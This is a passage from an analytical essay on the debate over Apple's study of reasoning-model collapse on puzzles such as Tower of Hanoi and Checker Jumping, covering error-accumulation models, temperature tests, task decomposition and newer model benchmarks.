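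The printed Tower of Hanoi prompts contain neither the gap nor that request, in either version of the paper. Claude may have misquoted its instructions, but it describes the same gap twice, so it more likely received a different text from the one Apple published. This helps the critics, because in at least three of the six repetitions Claude is responding to something odd or demanding in the prompt, and rechecking an answer is sensible when the question looks damaged. Apple's researchers can fairly reply that Claude had settled the doubt about the goal the first time, and that nothing in the prompt justified some of the other repetitions. But the example is poor evidence that Claude wastes effort on a clearly stated easy problem. If the same gap appeared in all the Tower of Hanoi prompts, it may also have lengthened the thinking in the other small puzzles.

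The second example, from River Crossing with two pairs, supports Apple's case much better. The system prompt contains a five-crossing solution that Claude could have copied as its answer. An actor and their agent cross, and the agent returns. Both agents then cross, and the second agent goes back to bring the remaining actor across.

In its fourth attempt, Claude makes exactly the first two of these crossings, then rejects the position because it overlooks an agent who is still on the near bank. For its final answer it starts the same way with the other pair, but at the third crossing it sends over the second actor and agent instead of the two agents. This is the illegal crossing that Claude overlooked when it approved its answer. (Apple's note on the example places the violation on the wrong bank.)

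None of the critics' objections explains this failure. The puzzle can be solved, and the answer is short. Claude said the rule was unclear but then restated it correctly, so its mistake was in applying it. One case doesn't show how often Claude made such mistakes with two pairs.

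## Do the results show a limit to what longer thinking can do?

Apple's researchers concluded that reasoning models run into a fundamental limit on test-time scaling, meaning that more thinking would not help them on the hardest puzzles. The debate has confused this conclusion with the observation that models think less on those puzzles, and with the much stronger claim that they cannot reason. Only the amount of thinking was measured directly.

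### Whether more thinking would have helped

The models could stop thinking at any point, so the fall in thinking tokens doesn't show whether they stopped too soon. A model might stop because it has judged the list of moves too tedious to write, as Claude did in Chan's rerun, or because further thinking would not help. To find out whether models stop too soon, an experimenter would have to make one continue past that point and see whether its accuracy on the same puzzle improves. Shojaee and colleagues report no such test, although they ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own servers and could have prevented it from ending its thinking.

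Utsho and colleagues found that longer thinking did not reliably bring more correct answers on harder puzzles. But comparing long and short attempts doesn't settle whether longer thinking has a limit, since an attempt may run long because it is going badly.

The pass@k comparison comes closer to showing a limit, because both kinds of model failed the hard puzzles even with more computation. But the extra tokens went into separate attempts, each of which started from scratch and could stop as early as before, so the comparison does not show what one longer attempt would achieve. Retrying also helps little when success is very unlikely. If an attempt has a 0.003 percent chance of being perfect, a thousand attempts have only about a 3 percent chance of including a perfect one. On the medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better at equal budgets, which suggests that longer thinking helped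 and that any limit applies only beyond some puzzle size.

Apple's data on first wrong moves don't settle the question either. On average across all puzzle sizes, the reasoning models got further before making a mistake. On sizes that neither kind of model could solve, the standard models occasionally got further. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the failures do not come simply from too little computation. But the reasoning models had also cut back their thinking on those sizes.

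### How small mistakes add up

A model can fail a long puzzle without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose it gets each move right with probability p, regardless of what came before. Its chance of getting all L moves right is then p^L, a formula that Mannem and colleagues also use. The table shows the result for Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect answers at 99% per move | Perfect answers at 99.9% per move |
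|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves can solve the six-disk puzzle about half the time. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, it could solve puzzles with about nine disks at a similar rate. A large improvement in reliability therefore looks small on a chart where performance is measured in disks.

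The same assumption predicts early mistakes. With a 1 percent error rate, the first wrong move comes on average at move 100, however long the full solution is. Claude's first mistake with ten disks typically came at about that point. These early mistakes are evidence against the output limit as the cause, and they are what one would expect from a small, steady error rate.

DeepSeek-R1's results fit this account well. If it solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles, a constant error rate per move would give about 3 percent at nine disks, and 25 attempts at that rate would often all fail.

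Claude's results don't fit a constant error rate per move. It solved most seven-disk puzzles, which requires at least about 99.5 percent accuracy per move. At that rate it should have solved at least a quarter of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. Its first mistake with eight disks typically came at move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2 percent per move, compared with at most about 0.5 percent with seven disks. Something besides the number of moves seems to have changed, and Claude may have been working less carefully.

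### A more detailed error model

In January 2026, Raju and Netrapalli proposed a more detailed version of this explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They trace the mistakes to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They argue that in a long repetitive task, the model gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up until their combined size crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token.

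They reject the simple formula p^L because it did not fit their data well, and because errors at different points in a task are probably related. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of different ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For a task of length c, with q equal to 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

Accuracy stays close to 100 percent on short tasks and then drops. When a task doubles in length, a model's accuracy falls from 80 percent to 33 percent, whereas a constant error rate would lower it only to 64 percent. Claude's accuracy falls even more steeply between seven and eight disks.

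Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For Tower of Hanoi they always used ten disks but asked only for the first c moves. They numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and told the models to choose the disk by writing the move number in binary and finding the rightmost 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

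Accuracy fell as c grew, much as it did in Apple's tests. This is strong evidence that carrying out more steps is enough to cause a collapse, because the puzzle stayed the same size and the models did not have to find a method. It is weaker evidence that attention causes the errors, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline.

The formula also failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. The researchers suspected the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer. When they made it follow one method, the formula worked again. A similar switch could explain why Claude's accuracy fell so abruptly, but nobody has tested this.

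The error rate also depends on how the task is written. Raju and Netrapalli prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials when multiplying, with every digit labeled by its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. At least some of the failures on long tasks therefore come from how the model works through the task, which a better prompt can change.

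### Removing the randomness

In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied to critics who blamed the collapse on random slips over long answers. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. The researchers set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that DeepSeek-R1 always took the most probable token, and it still collapsed.

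This rules out unlucky sampling as the whole explanation, but a model can also assign the highest probability to a wrong token, and it will then make the same mistake every time. The accumulated errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe are of this second kind, so the test is not evidence against their explanation.

The results are also less uniform than the researchers' summary, which says the failures came at roughly the same points with and without randomness. That is fair for Tower of Hanoi, where R1 collapsed at eight disks without randomness and nine with it. But in Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks without randomness and 30 with it. One likely reason is that at temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness, a model gives almost the same answer on every attempt. Apple's Blocks World has only one fixed start and target at each size, so repeating one wrong answer can reduce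 accuracy at that size to zero.

The sample sizes behind some of the percentages are also unclear. R1's 18.2 percent on eight disks cannot be a share of 25 samples, because any such share would be a multiple of 4 percent. It could be 4 of 22 or 2 of 11 if answers in the wrong format were excluded. But the 44.1 percent that "The Illusion of Thinking" reports for four blocks does not match any whole number of successes out of 25 or fewer, so it must come from a larger sample or some kind of average. These discrepancies don't undermine the collapse itself, but they mean that the difference between zero and 18.2 percent may be only two or four correct answers.

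### Failures on short puzzles

Apple's better reply is that models also failed on puzzles that take few moves. A model that got each move right 99 percent of the time would solve River Crossing with three pairs 90 percent of the time, but Claude failed at it. The same model would solve Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, a 24-move puzzle, 79 percent of the time, but the researchers report a collapse there too.

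A small error rate that is the same for every puzzle cannot explain this. Some moves must have been much harder for the models than others. River Crossing also required them to work out a plan, while they had probably already learned one for Tower of Hanoi. Compounding errors are therefore a good explanation for much of what happened in Tower of Hanoi, but not for the River Crossing results.

### Giving the models the algorithm

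Apple's researchers expected a model to do better if it only had to carry out a method rather than find one. They added step-by-step pseudocode for Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, but accuracy did not improve. They took this as evidence of a basic weakness in following logical steps.

If the models already knew the method, giving it to them would not prevent slips in carrying it out, so the result is unsurprising. Shojaee and colleagues recognised that the method might be too familiar for the test to mean much, so they repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement.

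But the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes only a trial-and-error search, in which the model tries every checker in turn, moves it one or two squares if the rules allow, and goes back when stuck. It gives no way of telling a good move from a bad one. With two checkers of each colour, a model that followed it literally would first slide one red checker forward and then slide the other up behind it. That would leave no legal moves, so the model would have to backtrack after only two moves.

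Searching like this may well be harder than the model's own way of solving the puzzle. A model could also sensibly ignore the advice, which would leave its accuracy unchanged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models can follow a direct method for Checker Jumping.

### Splitting up the work

*LEAD*, a March 2026 study by two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, one of them also at Apple, supplied such a method. Its prompt lists the patterns that make Checker Jumping impossible to finish and explains that any legal move that avoids them will work. The study tested four reasoning models without tools: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.1, and OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the last two set to low effort.

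The researchers compared three ways of solving the puzzles. A model could write the whole solution in one response, write as many steps as it chose and then restart from the new position, or write one step per call with no memory of the earlier ones. One step per call generally worked best, but GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could choose where to stop and restart.

In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's mistakes were rare and spread fairly evenly across steps. With up to twelve disks, no step went wrong in more than 8 percent of trials. Voting among several answers works well against errors like these, because the wrong answers are seldom the same. This helps explain how the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* could complete over a million moves. A single model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of doing that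 alone.

In Checker Jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most steps right almost every time, but at larger sizes they failed a few steps more than half the time. When they failed, they usually picked a legal move but then miscopied the board. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave one red checker out of a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the votes share. These errors look more like trouble with the notation than with the puzzle, and the researchers suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent them, but they did not test this.

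Their own remedy was to have the model predict eight steps at a time whenever its one-step answers disagreed. A program collected these predictions from the current position and the one before it, discarded any that contradicted the moves already made, and chose the next step by a vote among the rest. The table shows the results for o4-mini with 13 checkers of each colour, a puzzle that takes 195 moves.

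| Method | Tokens per attempt | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| One step per call | 460,000 | 0% |
| One step per call, with voting | 1.5 million | 0% |
| LEAD, with eight-step predictions | 7.0 million | 76% |

More computation raised a model's accuracy above zero, so a collapse to zero does not prove that further test-time scaling is useless. But tripling the tokens for voting did not help at this size. The extra computation helped only when another program organised it in a way that exposed the model's mistakes. This result does not contradict Apple's narrower observation that models do not use their remaining tokens well on their own.

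The study also gives a reason why one long response may be worse than many short ones. It cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), in which Sinha and colleagues tested standard and reasoning models on a long artificial task and argued that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. *LEAD* found that GPT-5.2, conversely, stayed accurate over eight steps if it got the first one right. In Apple's tests, an answer had already failed at its first wrong move, so this effect could have affected the result only through mistakes in the thinking before the answer.

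### How newer models do

Newer models get further, but they still fail on larger puzzles when they have no tools. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues published tests of six reasoning models: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report results by level of difficulty rather than by number of disks. All six models solved the two easiest levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini and DeepSeek solved the fourth.

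The models' ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 percent of all the tests, more than any other model, and solved logic problems up to the sixth level. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most heavily scrambled Rubik's Cube. Nearly all the models failed even the easiest level of Sudoku, which only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi solved. A Sudoku answer is just 81 digits long, so its length cannot explain these failures.

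Some of the other failures are harder to interpret. The researchers counted missing and incomplete answers separately from wrong ones, and Kimi gave no usable answer in nearly half of its tests. They did not raise the token budget for harder puzzles, so some of these models may have run out of tokens or stopped early.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) dealt with that problem by leaving out any puzzle whose shortest solution would not fit in a model's output. Across 101 models and 44 kinds of task, accuracy still fell sharply as the problems became more complex. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56 percent on the hardest group, which includes Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5's overall accuracy dropped by about 17 percent when it could not use tools. These are averages over many tasks, so they do not show how many disks either model could handle.

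None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the puzzle size at which one generation of models collapses is a poor guide to how the next will perform. GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent of Checker Jumping puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, when it was given the method and LEAD's program organised the work. The models Apple tested had collapsed at four of each colour, but they did not have that help.

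The Olympiad medals and the solved research problem that Quanta Magazine describes are far greater intellectual achievements than moving ten disks, but they involve a different kind of work. A mathematician, human or artificial, can look for a shorter route and recheck a doubtful step. Someone listing the moves for ten disks has no shorter route, and one uncorrected mistake makes the answer wrong. A model could therefore be very good at mathematics and still be unreliable at long routine calculations. The mathematical results make it very hard to argue that reasoning models cannot reason, but they do not show how long a routine calculation such a model can complete without a mistake.
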